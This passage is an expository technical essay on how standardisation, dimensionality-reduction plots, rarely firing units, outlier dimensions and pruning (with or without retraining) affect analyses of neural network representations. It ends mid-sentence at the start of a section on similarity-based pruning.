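Researchers often standardise the columns of *H* by subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every unit then contributes about 2 to the average squared distance. This prevents a few high-variance units from dominating the distances, but it inflates the contribution of units that hardly vary. In a layer with 10 units of standard deviation 1 and 90 of standard deviation 0.01, the 90 nearly constant units account for less than 0.1 per cent of the average squared distance before standardising and 90 per cent afterwards. If the variation in those 90 units is noise, most of the average squared distance after standardising also comes from noise.

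A unit that fires for one input in a thousand causes a different problem, because standardising it makes that input an extreme outlier. Suppose the unit's activation is 1 for that input and 0 for the rest. Before standardising, it adds 1 to the squared distance between that input and any other. Afterwards it adds about 1,000, although the average squared distance between inputs in a layer of 100 units is only about 200.

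Removing nearly constant units can therefore greatly change the distances and clusters computed from standardised activations, though it would hardly affect those computed from the original activations. Removing these units before standardising is sensible if their variation is noise, but harmful if it marks a rare but real kind of input. Variance alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A constant unit has to be left out or set to zero, because standardising it would mean dividing by a standard deviation of zero.

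Removing a unit that is always zero doesn't change the Euclidean distances between images, but it can change dissimilarities based on Pearson correlation. Pearson correlation subtracts each image's mean activation across units, and removing a zero changes that mean. *The Impact of Rarely-firing Nodes in Neural Networks on Representational Geometry*, by Truong, Bavaresco and Hasson, gives an example with three images and six units, the last of which is always zero. With all six units, the correlation is 0.62 between images A and B and 0.56 between B and C. Without the sixth unit, the correlations are −0.06 and 0.40, so B is now more similar to C than to A, even though the network's responses to the images haven't changed.

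### Why t-SNE and UMAP can change more than the distances

For each input *k*, t-SNE turns the squared distance *D*<sub>kl</sub> to every other input *l* into a neighbour probability proportional to exp(−*D*<sub>kl</sub>/2σ<sub>k</sub>²). It adjusts σ<sub>k</sub> so that each input has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, then searches for positions on the plane that give similar probabilities.

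Adding a constant *c* to every squared distance multiplies all these exponentials for input *k* by the same factor, exp(−*c*/2σ<sub>k</sub>²). The factor cancels when t-SNE divides by their sum, so the probabilities and the picture stay the same. Omitting units subtracts from squared distances. In the earlier example, it subtracted an average of 38 both between and within groups. If it had subtracted exactly 38 for every pair, t-SNE could produce the same picture before and after, even though the ratio of the averages rose from 1.25 to 6. Omitting many units that carry independent noise comes close to this, because their total contribution is nearly the same for every pair.

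Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that any t-SNE plot showing clusters could also come from data in which the same clusters are arbitrarily weak. They demonstrated this on measurements of 2,638 single cells by building a second dataset that had almost no separation between clusters but produced a practically indistinguishable plot.

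Conversely, Bergam and colleagues show that two datasets with almost identical distances can have entirely different t-SNE plots. They took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the distances by about 1 per cent, and obtained strikingly different plots. This instability is greatest when all distances are nearly equal, as often happens in data with many dimensions. The researchers constructed their changes to the distances deliberately, and omitting arbitrary units need not have so large an effect. But their results show that a new arrangement in a t-SNE plot is weak evidence of a large change in *H*.

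UMAP is sensitive for a related reason. When several rows are almost equally close to a given row, a small reduction in these distances can change which of them UMAP links to it. Gaining or losing a few links can then move groups closer together or farther apart. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Chari and Pachter, who found that UMAP and t-SNE often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters in single-cell data.

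These results weaken the evidence from the t-SNE plots in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, which still showed clusters for handwritten fours and nines after 95 per cent of the weights were removed. Clusters that are compact in a t-SNE plot may not be equally compact in the layer. The network's continued accuracy is better evidence that the two digits remained separable, but with only two classes, the representation had little structure to lose.

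That experiment also removed weights rather than units. It deleted the smallest weights in one step, without retraining, and all 24 hidden units still responded to at least some images afterwards. The paper infers that the essential connections are spread across the whole layer. If so, the result supports pruning weights but gives no reason to expect the same result after removing most of the units.

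### Rarely firing units

Units that are silent on most inputs seem the safest to remove. In *Using deep neural networks for modeling representational spaces*, Truong and Hasson trained the small image classifier LeNet5 on CIFAR-10 and recorded its last hidden layer, which has 84 units, on 10,000 test images. They scored each unit by its share of zeros and removed the most silent units in steps of 10 per cent. After each step, they correlated the table of similarities between classes with the table from the complete layer. They repeated this with 50 networks trained from different starting weights.

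Removing the most silent fifth of the units left the squared correlation close to 1. It dropped sharply only when 30 per cent or fewer of the units remained. Removing every unit that was silent on more than half of the images also changed little, which Truong and Hasson had not expected.

The distance formula explains only part of this. If a unit has activation *a* on a share *p* of inputs and is silent on the rest, its average contribution to the squared distance is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*². At *p* = 0.05 that is about 0.1*a*², so omitting the unit changes distances little unless *a* is large. At *p* = 0.5 the contribution reaches its maximum of 0.5*a*², so a unit that is silent half of the time can contribute a lot to distances. The most likely reason that such units were dispensable is that the remaining units reproduced the same pattern, and a correlation is unaffected if all the distances shrink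 by the same factor.

The test was also coarse, because Truong and Hasson averaged the activations within each class before comparing classes. Ten classes gave only 45 similarities, and two kinds of dog could merge completely without changing any of them, as long as the average for dogs stayed the same. Truong and Hasson also computed the scores and the similarities from the same images, so it is unclear whether their choice of units would suit new images.

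In the later study with Bavaresco, they trained 50 LeNet5 networks on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. About 40 per cent of the units were silent on more than 80 per cent of inputs. When units were added back from most to least active, the first 80 per cent reproduced the full table of similarities. The remaining fifth was therefore unnecessary for that table, but in some CIFAR-10 cases it reached a squared correlation of over 0.4 with the table on its own. The most active 30 per cent reached over 0.9. The rarely firing units thus contained a weaker version of the layer's geometry, most of which the other units also carried.

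Truong and colleagues then examined units that never fire for one category of image. In VGG-19, they found the units that did not fire for any of 120 photographs of fruit and recorded those units' responses to ImageNet's far more varied test images. The images with the strongest responses along the main direction of variation had repeated vertical patterns and showed dogs, people or both. For units that did not fire for furniture, the corresponding images had a single foreground object against a patterned background.

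Omitting those units from a plot of the fruit photographs leaves the straight-line distances unchanged. But reusing the same reduced set for dog photographs could hide a distinction that the network makes. "Rarely firing" describes a unit's behaviour on a particular collection of inputs, so a researcher needs to measure it again when the collection changes.

### Pruned networks and the choice of similarity score

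Results from pruning and retraining look less reassuring. In *On the Similarity between Hidden Layers*, Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues trained image classifiers on between two and ten classes of CIFAR-10. In each of 20 successive rounds, they removed 10 or 20 per cent of the weights, starting with the smallest, reset the remaining weights to their values from the third epoch, and retrained the network. They then compared the layers of each pruned network with those of the original on 5,000 images.

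The similarity score is the average of the correlations found by canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA looks for weighted combinations of units in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other. Even at small pruning rates, the pruned layers differed from the originals. In the networks for six or more classes, similarity was high in the first layer, lowest around the middle, and high again near the output.

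Ansuini and colleagues removed weights instead of units and trained the network further, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of leaving units out. They repeated the pruning 20 times, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But they did not compare against an unpruned copy given the same extra training, as Zhang did, so some of the difference may come from retraining.

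The size of the difference also depends heavily on the score. *Investigating Similarity Metrics for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to larger networks, a second dataset and three more scores. Pruning left about 1.5 per cent of the weights. In a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the CCA-based score fell to about 0.35 in the middle layers, whereas CKA never fell below 0.75 in any layer, so a researcher could describe the same middle layers as transformed or as largely preserved, depending on the score. In a ResNet, the CCA-based score stayed above 0.40 and CKA stayed around 0.90 or higher.

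Ansuini and colleagues left open why the CKA and CCA results disagree, but Kang and colleagues' formulas suggest a reason. CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, while CCA weights all the directions it includes equally. The two results would be consistent if pruning and retraining preserved the directions that account for most of the distances and altered many of the weaker ones.

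CKA can stay high even when a representation completely loses something the network uses, such as the low-variance hard feature in the example from Lampinen and colleagues. A simplified layer might have just two uncorrelated features, each varying along one direction, with ten times as much variance in one as in the other. Deleting the weaker feature completely would lower CKA only from 1 to 10/√101, or about 0.995. A researcher would ordinarily take a score that high as proof that nothing of interest had changed.

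The same bias affects methods that learn a compressed description of a layer. Autoencoders are networks trained to reproduce activations from such a description. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that they favour high-variance features because their training minimises squared error. They may neglect other features that matter to the computation.

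### Dimensions that dominate language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass a list of numbers from layer to layer for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers call each position in the list a dimension. In a table of activations, a dimension is a column, like a hidden unit.

A few of these columns can account for nearly all the apparent similarity between tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four language models with 768 dimensions per layer: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They measured cosine similarity, Σ<sub>i</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>/(|*u*||*v*|), which, like squared distance, is a sum with one term per dimension. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for 97 per cent of the average similarity between random tokens. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for at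 least 99 per cent.

They then removed the largest contributor, one column of 768, and compared the similarities before and after. The new similarities explained only 2.8 per cent of the variance in the old ones in the last layer of XLNet and 4.6 per cent in the eleventh layer of BERT, so removing that column almost completely changed which tokens looked alike. Using straight-line distance led to similar conclusions.

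The variance formula explains why random omission is unreliable in such layers. Half of all random selections of 384 dimensions include the dominant one, and these show a very different structure from the rest.

Timkey and van Schijndel also ablated each dimension and measured how much the model's predictions for the next or missing word changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, ablating the dimensions that dominated the similarities made almost no difference to the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on similarity and its influence on predictions was smaller in BERT. Many of the dominant dimensions responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text. Standardising the dimensions brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning in nearly every layer. Here the highest-variance dimensions were obscuring structure, and a researcher who kept only those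 would have discarded most of what the layer represents about words.

Dominant dimensions are not always dispensable. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) further trained eight language models on five tasks that each have two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. For each model and task, they took the dimension with the highest variance and classified sentences by whether its value was above or below a threshold. The table shows the results averaged over the five tasks.

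| Model | Accuracy with all dimensions | Accuracy with one dimension | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 2.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 6.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 11.4% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 16.3% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% |

On film reviews, GPT-2 scored 91.7 per cent using a single dimension and 91.8 per cent using all of them. In BERT, the highest-variance dimension did badly on a question-answering task, but the fifth highest lost only 0.56 per cent. Across dimensions, accuracy rose strongly with variance.

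Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether models trained only on general text depend on these dimensions to predict words, whereas Rudman and colleagues tested whether the dimensions contain the answer to a narrower task after further training on that task. Even if a dimension contains the answer, the model might use other dimensions to reach its own, so Rudman and colleagues would need an ablation to support their claim that a single dimension drives the model's decisions.

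More recent ablations have had large effects on word prediction. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) searched the last layers of eight newer models for dimensions with extreme values on at least half of the inputs. They found between 4 and 38 per model, out of several thousand. Setting these dimensions to zero reduced next-word accuracy from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in Qwen-14B and from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent in Pythia-12B, but by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

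In most of the models, these dimensions raised the probability of common words such as "the" and "in". With only its 36 extreme dimensions left on, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens across 50,000 texts, compared with 7,504 normally. Zero is far outside the usual range of such dimensions, so it would be useful to also test the model with them held at their means. This would show whether the model depends on their variation or only on the constant amount by which they raise the probability of common words.

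A dimension with a large, constant value adds nothing to the straight-line distance between any two inputs, so removing it doesn't change a PCA plot, even if the model's predictions depend on it. The same dimension does, however, push every cosine similarity towards 1.

Researchers also disagree about massive activations, even larger values that appear on only a few tokens, often the first one in a text. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that suppressing them does not harm every model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they are a side effect of using the same dimensions for both intermediate work and the answer. It gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer, but the same kind of extreme value developed inside that channel during training. Pressure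 to keep the channel sparse made the value more extreme. The paper takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function, although the experiment does not identify what that function is.

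## What does a comparison with random removal show?

Suppose a researcher keeps the 20 highest-scoring units in a layer of 100 and sees a symmetry in their activation maps that nobody had noticed in the full set. Selecting by importance may have isolated the units that carry the symmetry. But 20 maps are also easier to inspect than 100, so perhaps any 20 would have shown it. To find out, the researcher can select 20 units at random many times and draw their maps each time. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) also describes random pruning as a control for judging more principled methods.

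If the symmetry is just as clear after random removal, the gain came from having fewer units to look at, not from the score. The symmetry must then be common in the layer and not depend on the choice of units, which strengthens the case for it. But the result undermines the claim that the low-scoring units were obscuring it.

If the symmetry appears only after targeted removal, the choice of units affects the result, but this doesn't show that the result is accurate. The low-scoring units may have obscured a structure that runs through the whole layer. Or the score may favour units with symmetrical maps, so that the remaining fifth of the layer looks symmetrical when the layer as a whole is not. If the score measured symmetry directly, targeted removal would always leave more symmetry than random removal, even if the other 80 units had none. Class selectivity has nearly the same problem when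 the structure being studied is a set of clusters, one per class.

A comparison with random removal can also show that targeted removal has discarded information. In the layer with four shape units and four colour units, red and blue inputs merge after targeted removal but stay apart in 69 of the 70 random selections.

### Choosing a fair control

A single random selection can mislead, as the variance formula for distances shows, so the researcher needs many. The researcher also needs a numerical measure to compare the selections, such as the distance between clusters relative to their width, and can then report where the targeted selection falls in the distribution of random ones. If *b* out of *R* random selections do at least as well as the targeted one, (*b* + 1)/(*R* + 1) is the usual estimate of how often an importance score no better than chance would do this well. With 99 random selections,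 none of them as good, the estimate is 1 per cent, but with only two random selections it cannot fall below a third.

The random selections should also take the same number of units from each layer as the importance score does. Otherwise, a score that ranks units across a whole network could outperform random removal just by sparing the layers that matter most. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested weight size and three other scores (SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow) for choosing which individual weights to delete before training. All four generally led to higher accuracy after training than random pruning did. They then shuffled each score's choices within each layer, so that every layer still lost the same number of weights but the weights were chosen at random. Accuracy stayed the same or rose. The scores' advantage over random pruning had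 come from better proportions between layers, and their choice of particular weights had contributed nothing.

A further control matches the randomly removed units to the targeted ones by the variance of their activations. If the lower-scoring units have little variance, removing them shrinks distances much less than removing the same number at random, so random removal may look more destructive simply because it removes more variance. The researcher can sort the units into groups of similar variance and, for each targeted unit, remove a random one from the same group instead. If the picture after targeted removal still differs from those after matched random removal, variance does not explain the difference. This control does not work when the score is variance itself, because the matched selections would contain nearly the same units as the targeted one.

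The researcher can also remove the highest-scoring units and keep the lowest. If the score measures what its designers intended, this should harm the network more than removing the lowest-scoring ones. Frankle and colleagues found that it did for weight size, SNIP and SynFlow, but that it made no difference for GraSP, which casts doubt on the reasoning behind that score. In a visual analysis, the inverted selection also shows units that the targeted picture leaves out.

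The scores failed the shuffling test only on untrained networks. When Frankle and colleagues pruned by weight size after training, shuffling lowered accuracy. SNIP and SynFlow also became more sensitive to shuffling once the network had trained for a while. Training evidently makes some weights matter more than others in the same layer, so a good score can identify those weights in a trained network.

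### A selection that beats chance but hides half the layer

Mele and colleagues, whose study dates from September 2026, worked with networks whose organisation they already knew. They could therefore check both how well a selection of units performed and what it left out. To score a set of kept units, they calculated its mapping entropy in four steps:

1. Record which units are positive and which are negative on each input. This gives a pattern *φ* of *K* signs, and *p*(*φ*) is the share of inputs with that pattern.
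2. Keep only the signs of the selected units. Patterns that differ only in the discarded units now merge, and their shares add up.
3. Divide each merged share equally among the patterns that went into it. This gives a reconstructed share *q*(*φ*) for every original pattern.
4. Compute the mapping entropy, *S* = Σ<sub>φ</sub> *p*(*φ*) log [*p*(*φ*)/*q*(*φ*)].

The sum in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the reconstruction is perfect, and the best selection of a given size has the lowest value. For a layer of ten units, Mele and colleagues checked every possible selection. For larger layers they used simulated annealing, a random search in which the chance of accepting a worse solution falls over time.

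For example, suppose a layer has two units, A and B. Both are positive on 40 per cent of inputs, only A is positive on 10 per cent, only B is positive on 25 per cent, and neither is positive on 25 per cent. Keeping only A merges the first two patterns into one with a 50 per cent share, which step 3 splits equally, giving each pattern 25 per cent. The other two patterns also merge and are split into 25 per cent each. The mapping entropy is 0.096, using natural logarithms. Keeping only B gives reconstructed shares of 32.5 per cent for both, 17.5 for only A, 32.5 for only B and 17.5 for neither. The mapping entropy is then 0.051, which is lower, so B is the better unit to keep.

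Under this definition, if all four patterns were equally common, discarding either unit would give a mapping entropy of zero, even though the researcher could no longer tell apart inputs that differ only in that unit. Strictly, mapping entropy measures how well someone could recover the frequencies of the original patterns from those of the merged ones, although Mele and colleagues describe it as a loss of discriminatory power.

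They tested the score on their network of 15 localised and 15 oscillatory units, comparing the accuracy of the best selection with that of random selections of the same size. They kept the hidden units' weights fixed and refitted only the constant that sets the threshold between the two answers. Without refitting, nearly every reduced network would have scored about 50 per cent, because removing units shifts the output to one side of the threshold.

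The best selection of 8 or 12 units was more accurate than a typical random one at every stage of training examined. The advantage was smaller at 15 and 18 units, and at 22 the two were almost indistinguishable. This is expected, because any two selections of 22 units from 30 share at least 14.

The results were similar for a network with 30 hidden units that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens in randomly shifted images. Selections of about 3 to 12 units were well above most random selections and often near the top of the random range, but this advantage faded as the selections grew.

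The score does better than random removal, at least when it discards more than half of the layer. But in the network with two types of unit, the units it selects are a poor guide to how the layer is organised. After 100 epochs, almost all of them were localised. By 1,000 epochs, the majority type depended on the number of units kept, with oscillatory units becoming the majority at about six or seven.

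This switch is a property of the layer, not a fault in the search. Mele and colleagues also estimated how mapping entropy was distributed over selections of 15 units, for every possible mix of the two types. The lowest values occurred when nearly all the units were of one type or the other. At epoch 100, mapping entropy was about 0.26 for the purely localised selection and 0.31 for the purely oscillatory one. The two were about equal around epoch 200. By epoch 1,000, the localised selection had risen to about 0.38, while the oscillatory one had stayed between 0.31 and 0.33.

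A random selection of 12 units, by contrast, has six of each type on average and leaves one type out only about once in 95,000 draws. It is usually less accurate, but it would better represent the kinds of unit in the layer. A subset can therefore be more accurate than a random one and still misrepresent how the layer is organised. Accuracy depends only on whether the kept units can do the task, and here either type can do it alone.

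A matched control would help to explain the higher accuracy. If random selections of 12 oscillatory units did just as well, the gain would come from keeping a single type of unit, and which ones were kept would hardly matter.

In the teacher–student networks, small selections missed part of the structure that Mele and colleagues had built in. They set each student unit's weights to √(1 − *η*²) **B** + *η***v**, where **B** is the teacher unit's weight vector and **v** is a random direction at right angles to it, so that *η* controlled how closely the student unit copied the teacher unit. The copies are exact at *η* = 0, and at *η* = 0.1 their weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the teacher's. But even then, the best pair of units out of ten consisted of two copies of the same teacher unit. A researcher who looked only at this pair would miss the other of the teacher's two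 units.

Students that learned from the teacher's examples had the same problem, although their average mismatch was only about 0.04. This is why representing the teacher's units equally required four of the ten units in the small network and 15 of the 25 in the large one. In the large network, selections of about ten units still included three copies of some teacher units and too few of others.

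Mele and colleagues interpret these larger sizes as a measure of how far the student's units are from exact copies. The odd consequence of the definition may also contribute. In the small network with exact copies, the four possible sign combinations of the two teacher units are equally common, apart from chance variation in the sample. Two copies of one teacher unit therefore have almost the same mapping entropy as one copy of each, and a slight mismatch can determine which pair is chosen.

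These experiments do not compare mapping entropy with scores that use the task, such as the gradient estimate. Mele and colleagues left that comparison to future work because they designed their score not to use the right answers.

### Random pruning followed by retraining

Much of the other evidence on random removal comes from research on compression, in which the pruned network usually gets further training. Random removal has done surprisingly well there against importance scores. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) compared it with six such scores on VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. They removed filters, the hidden units of an image network, each of which applies the same weights at every position in the image. They pruned one layer at a time, starting with the last, and retrained the network after each layer and again at the end. The table shows the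 final accuracy for random removal and for the scores that did best and worst overall. The unpruned network reached 69 per cent.

| How they chose the filters | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| At random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Smallest gradients | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Only the weight-size score clearly beat random removal at all three levels, and the gradient score did worse than random removal. This retraining used a tenth of the training images. When Mittal and colleagues used all of them, weight size's lead at 50 per cent shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6. In ResNet-50, which has more layers, random removal was slightly ahead of weight size in all six comparisons. They give only one figure for random removal at each level, with no spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

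Mittal and colleagues concluded that pruned networks recover because of their plasticity (the remaining filters can adapt), not because the scores are sound. They also measured accuracy immediately after pruning each layer, before retraining. Random removal lowered accuracy no more than removal by score, except in the first four layers, where removing the filters with the smallest weights lowered it less. That result is more relevant to an analysis without retraining, but it is still not a clean test, because they had already retrained the network after pruning the later layers.

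Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, found a similar weakness in three methods that delete individual weights and then train the rest from their starting values. They used images with scrambled pixels and random labels to choose which weights to delete, then trained the remaining weights on the real images. These networks were as accurate as those pruned with real data. Randomly rearranging the remaining connections within each layer did not reduce accuracy either.

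Su and colleagues then pruned at random instead of by score, using a fixed proportion for each layer modelled on the proportions the three methods had produced. With 90 per cent of the weights removed from VGG-19, random pruning gave 93.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.0 to 93.7 per cent for the three methods and 93.7 per cent for the full network. Methods that keep the weights' trained values did pass the tests. In a 32-layer ResNet pruned by 90 per cent, shuffling the surviving values within each layer before retraining lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 92.4 per cent.

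The effect of random pruning also depends on the size of the network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, deleted random weights before training. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet could hardly match the accuracy of its full version even with only 10 or 20 per cent of its weights removed, while 56- and 110-layer ResNets matched their full versions with 60 to 70 per cent removed. A random half of the connections may therefore be a much worse substitute for the whole network when the network is small.

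Later work on language models suggests that the choice of score also matters less in large networks. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, deleted weights from models with up to 72 billion parameters, then adjusted the remaining weights one block at a time so that each block's activations matched those of the original model. After this step, sophisticated scores had a smaller advantage over simple ones in larger models. Even the simple scores, such as weight size, use information about the weights, so this is only indirect evidence about random removal.

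The choice of individual weights can still matter. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) presents a method that searches for good sets of weights to keep. In a 20-layer ResNet, its selections outperformed inverted versions and versions shuffled within each layer, especially when few weights remained. The earlier ties with random pruning therefore depended on the importance scores used as well as the networks' ability to recover.

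### Why retraining blurs the comparison

After retraining, a network's accuracy depends on what the surviving units can learn as well as on what they did before. Suppose one selection keeps a layer's only detector for the digit six and another discards it. Before retraining, the second network fails on sixes. With enough retraining, another unit learns to detect them and the two networks reach the same accuracy. Their equal accuracy is evidence that the smaller layer had enough capacity for the task, but not that the two selections held the same information in the original network. A researcher who leaves units out when analysing the original network needs to know what information the remaining units held there.

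*Small LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one method halved a language model by removing the channels with the weakest activations. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to about 24,700 on a collection of web pages, far higher than any usable model's. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, the model was about as good as models that other methods had pruned by half. Anyone who compared only the retrained models would have missed that removing these channels had almost completely broken the original.

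If random and targeted pruning perform equally well after retraining, that is therefore weak evidence about how well either reveals the original network's structure. To find out whether an importance score improves the analysis of that structure, researchers have to compare it with random removal without retraining, and measure the structure itself as well as accuracy.

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy before any retraining in four language models specialised for mathematics or programming. The researchers scored each hidden unit by how much more active it was on the model's speciality than on general questions and conversation, divided by the standard deviation of its activation. They then removed the lowest-scoring 5 to 35 per cent of units in every layer. Removing the same number of units at random lowered accuracy more in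 every model and at every level. Performance collapsed when they instead removed roughly the highest-scoring 10 per cent.

Low-scoring units were not always dispensable, however. Removing the lowest 10 per cent from the larger mathematics model lowered its accuracy only from 94.5 to 92.2 per cent, but removing the lowest 5 per cent from the smaller programming model lowered its accuracy from 62.8 to 47.6 per cent. With 35 per cent of its units removed, the mathematics model's accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent, and further training raised it to 73.8 per cent.

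Siam and colleagues used only two random selections at each level. The result was consistent across models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but two selections are too few to show how much the effect of random removal varies. The experiment supports using the score to identify the units these models need for their speciality. A picture of only the kept units would still exaggerate how specialised the model is, because removal by score starts with the units that respond more strongly to other kinds of text.

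## Is there order hidden under redundant units in networks trained to draw one image?

A network trained to draw one image takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour. Running it over the whole grid produces the picture and a complete activation map for each hidden unit. Most other networks have too many possible inputs for anyone to see what a hidden unit does on all of them. If a few orderly units are hidden among many useless ones, researchers have the best chance of seeing them in a network that draws one image.

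Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture but were produced in different ways. Each network's inputs are a pixel's horizontal position *x* and vertical position *y*, both from −1 to 1, its distance from the centre, and a constant. The outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Units apply different functions, such as a sine or a bell-shaped Gaussian. A unit that computes the Gaussian of *x* gives the same value at *x* and −*x*, so its output across the image has perfect left–right symmetry.

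### Two networks that draw the same skull

The first networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures without being given a target. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor picked favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined the networks that drew them. The algorithm could also add units and connections, so the networks started small and grew.

Kumar and colleagues took three of the evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. For each picture, they then trained a second network with the same layers and units to reproduce it, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the standard method. After 100,000 steps on all 256 × 256 pixels, the two skull images looked practically identical.

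The activation maps of the two networks look very different. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network has only 24 distinct maps, and many of its other units just pass copies on to later layers. In the gradient-trained network, the maps are an irregular patchwork with many fine ripples, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers without it.

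Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means features that should vary separately, such as the apple's stem and its body, affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

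Networks with only ReLU units also had disorderly maps, so the unusual mix of functions is not the cause. In the ReLU skull network, many maps looked like a skull overlaid with erratic ripples, which cancelled out before reaching the output.

### Two checks on the disorder

A layer can hold orderly features that no single unit displays, because each unit mixes several of them. To look for such features, Kumar and colleagues applied PCA to each layer of the gradient-trained skull network and drew the principal components as maps. These maps were slightly better organised than the units' own, but far less orderly than those of the evolved network.

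This check also bears on redundancy. Each component is a weighted sum of the units' maps, and a weighted sum of symmetric maps is symmetric. So if the layer consisted of many copies of a few symmetric maps, plus some faint clutter, the leading components would be symmetric too. The result is evidence against this possibility, but it doesn't rule out a small orderly group of units with too little variance to show in the leading components.

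Kumar and colleagues also checked what happened to the picture when they varied one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the gradient-trained skull network, every weight produced meaningless distortion. They chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, and published all the sweeps.

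Suppose an output is a weighted sum Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>, where *f*<sub>i</sub> is the map of unit *i* in the last hidden layer. Raising *w*<sub>i</sub> by δ adds δ*f*<sub>i</sub> to the output, so a symmetric output stays symmetric only if *f*<sub>i</sub> is symmetric. Sweeping *w*<sub>i</sub> therefore tests the map of unit *i*, but the result also depends on the unit's strength, because sweeping the weight of a nearly constant unit changes almost nothing in the drawing except for an even shift in colour.

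Kumar and colleagues repeated the sweeps in random directions, changing several weights at once, so that the result would not depend on which features line up with single units. The evolved network still produced sensible, symmetric variations, and the gradient-trained network still produced distortions.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that evolved and gradient-trained networks differ in how much they forget as well as in how their maps look. They repeatedly trained networks towards a changed version of a picture and back, using only some of the pixels, and then measured the damage to the rest. When the changes suited the evolved networks' organisation, such as opening the skull's mouth, those networks lost much less than the gradient-trained ones. But training changes all of a network's units, so an orderly minority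 would not necessarily protect the picture. The result is therefore evidence about the whole network and leaves open whether part of it is orderly.

### Could the order be there but buried?

The gradient-trained networks had far more capacity than they needed. In the layered version of an evolved network, most possible connections have a weight of zero, whereas gradient descent could use all of them. The gradient-trained skull network could therefore plausibly also contain a small, orderly drawing mechanism, surrounded by units that duplicate it or do nothing.

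Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this idea in *Are UFOs Real?*. They trained an ordinary network to draw the butterfly and found mostly irregular maps, but some units captured the butterfly's symmetry. Because they selected these maps for their regularity, the maps show that such units exist, but not that they are common or produce most of the image.

The colour scale can also exaggerate the disorder. Sheppard and colleagues rescale each map separately, so that red marks that unit's lowest activation and blue its highest. A unit that varies between 0.500 and 0.501 therefore looks as vivid as one that varies between −1 and 1. If 90 of 100 units are almost constant except for faint, irregular ripples, nine tenths of the figure will look disorderly even if those units hardly affect the image the network draws.

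A common colour scale makes low-variance units look pale, but they can still be important. A fairer figure would keep the common scale and either print each unit's ablation score beside its map or make the maps of important units larger.

Even with a good importance score, units whose ripples cancel out can each score high, like the units in Sharma and colleagues' network that cancelled one another's influence. The ReLU skull network seems to contain such units. Removing low-scoring units would then keep these disorderly maps and might discard orderly ones that have backups.

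"Redundancy" also has two meanings in this dispute. It can mean that units have near-identical maps. Kumar and colleagues use it for separate mechanisms that do a job one could do, which they count as part of fracture, and the maps of those mechanisms need not look alike. For example, if one unit draws the left eye socket and another draws the right, they split a single regularity between them, but their maps are active in different places. Removing near-identical maps would not join these two units into one mechanism.

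### Pruning by similarity

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, took up the possibility that gradient descent already learns partly orderly features and redundancy obscures them. Their method, similarity-based pruning, treats each layer separately:

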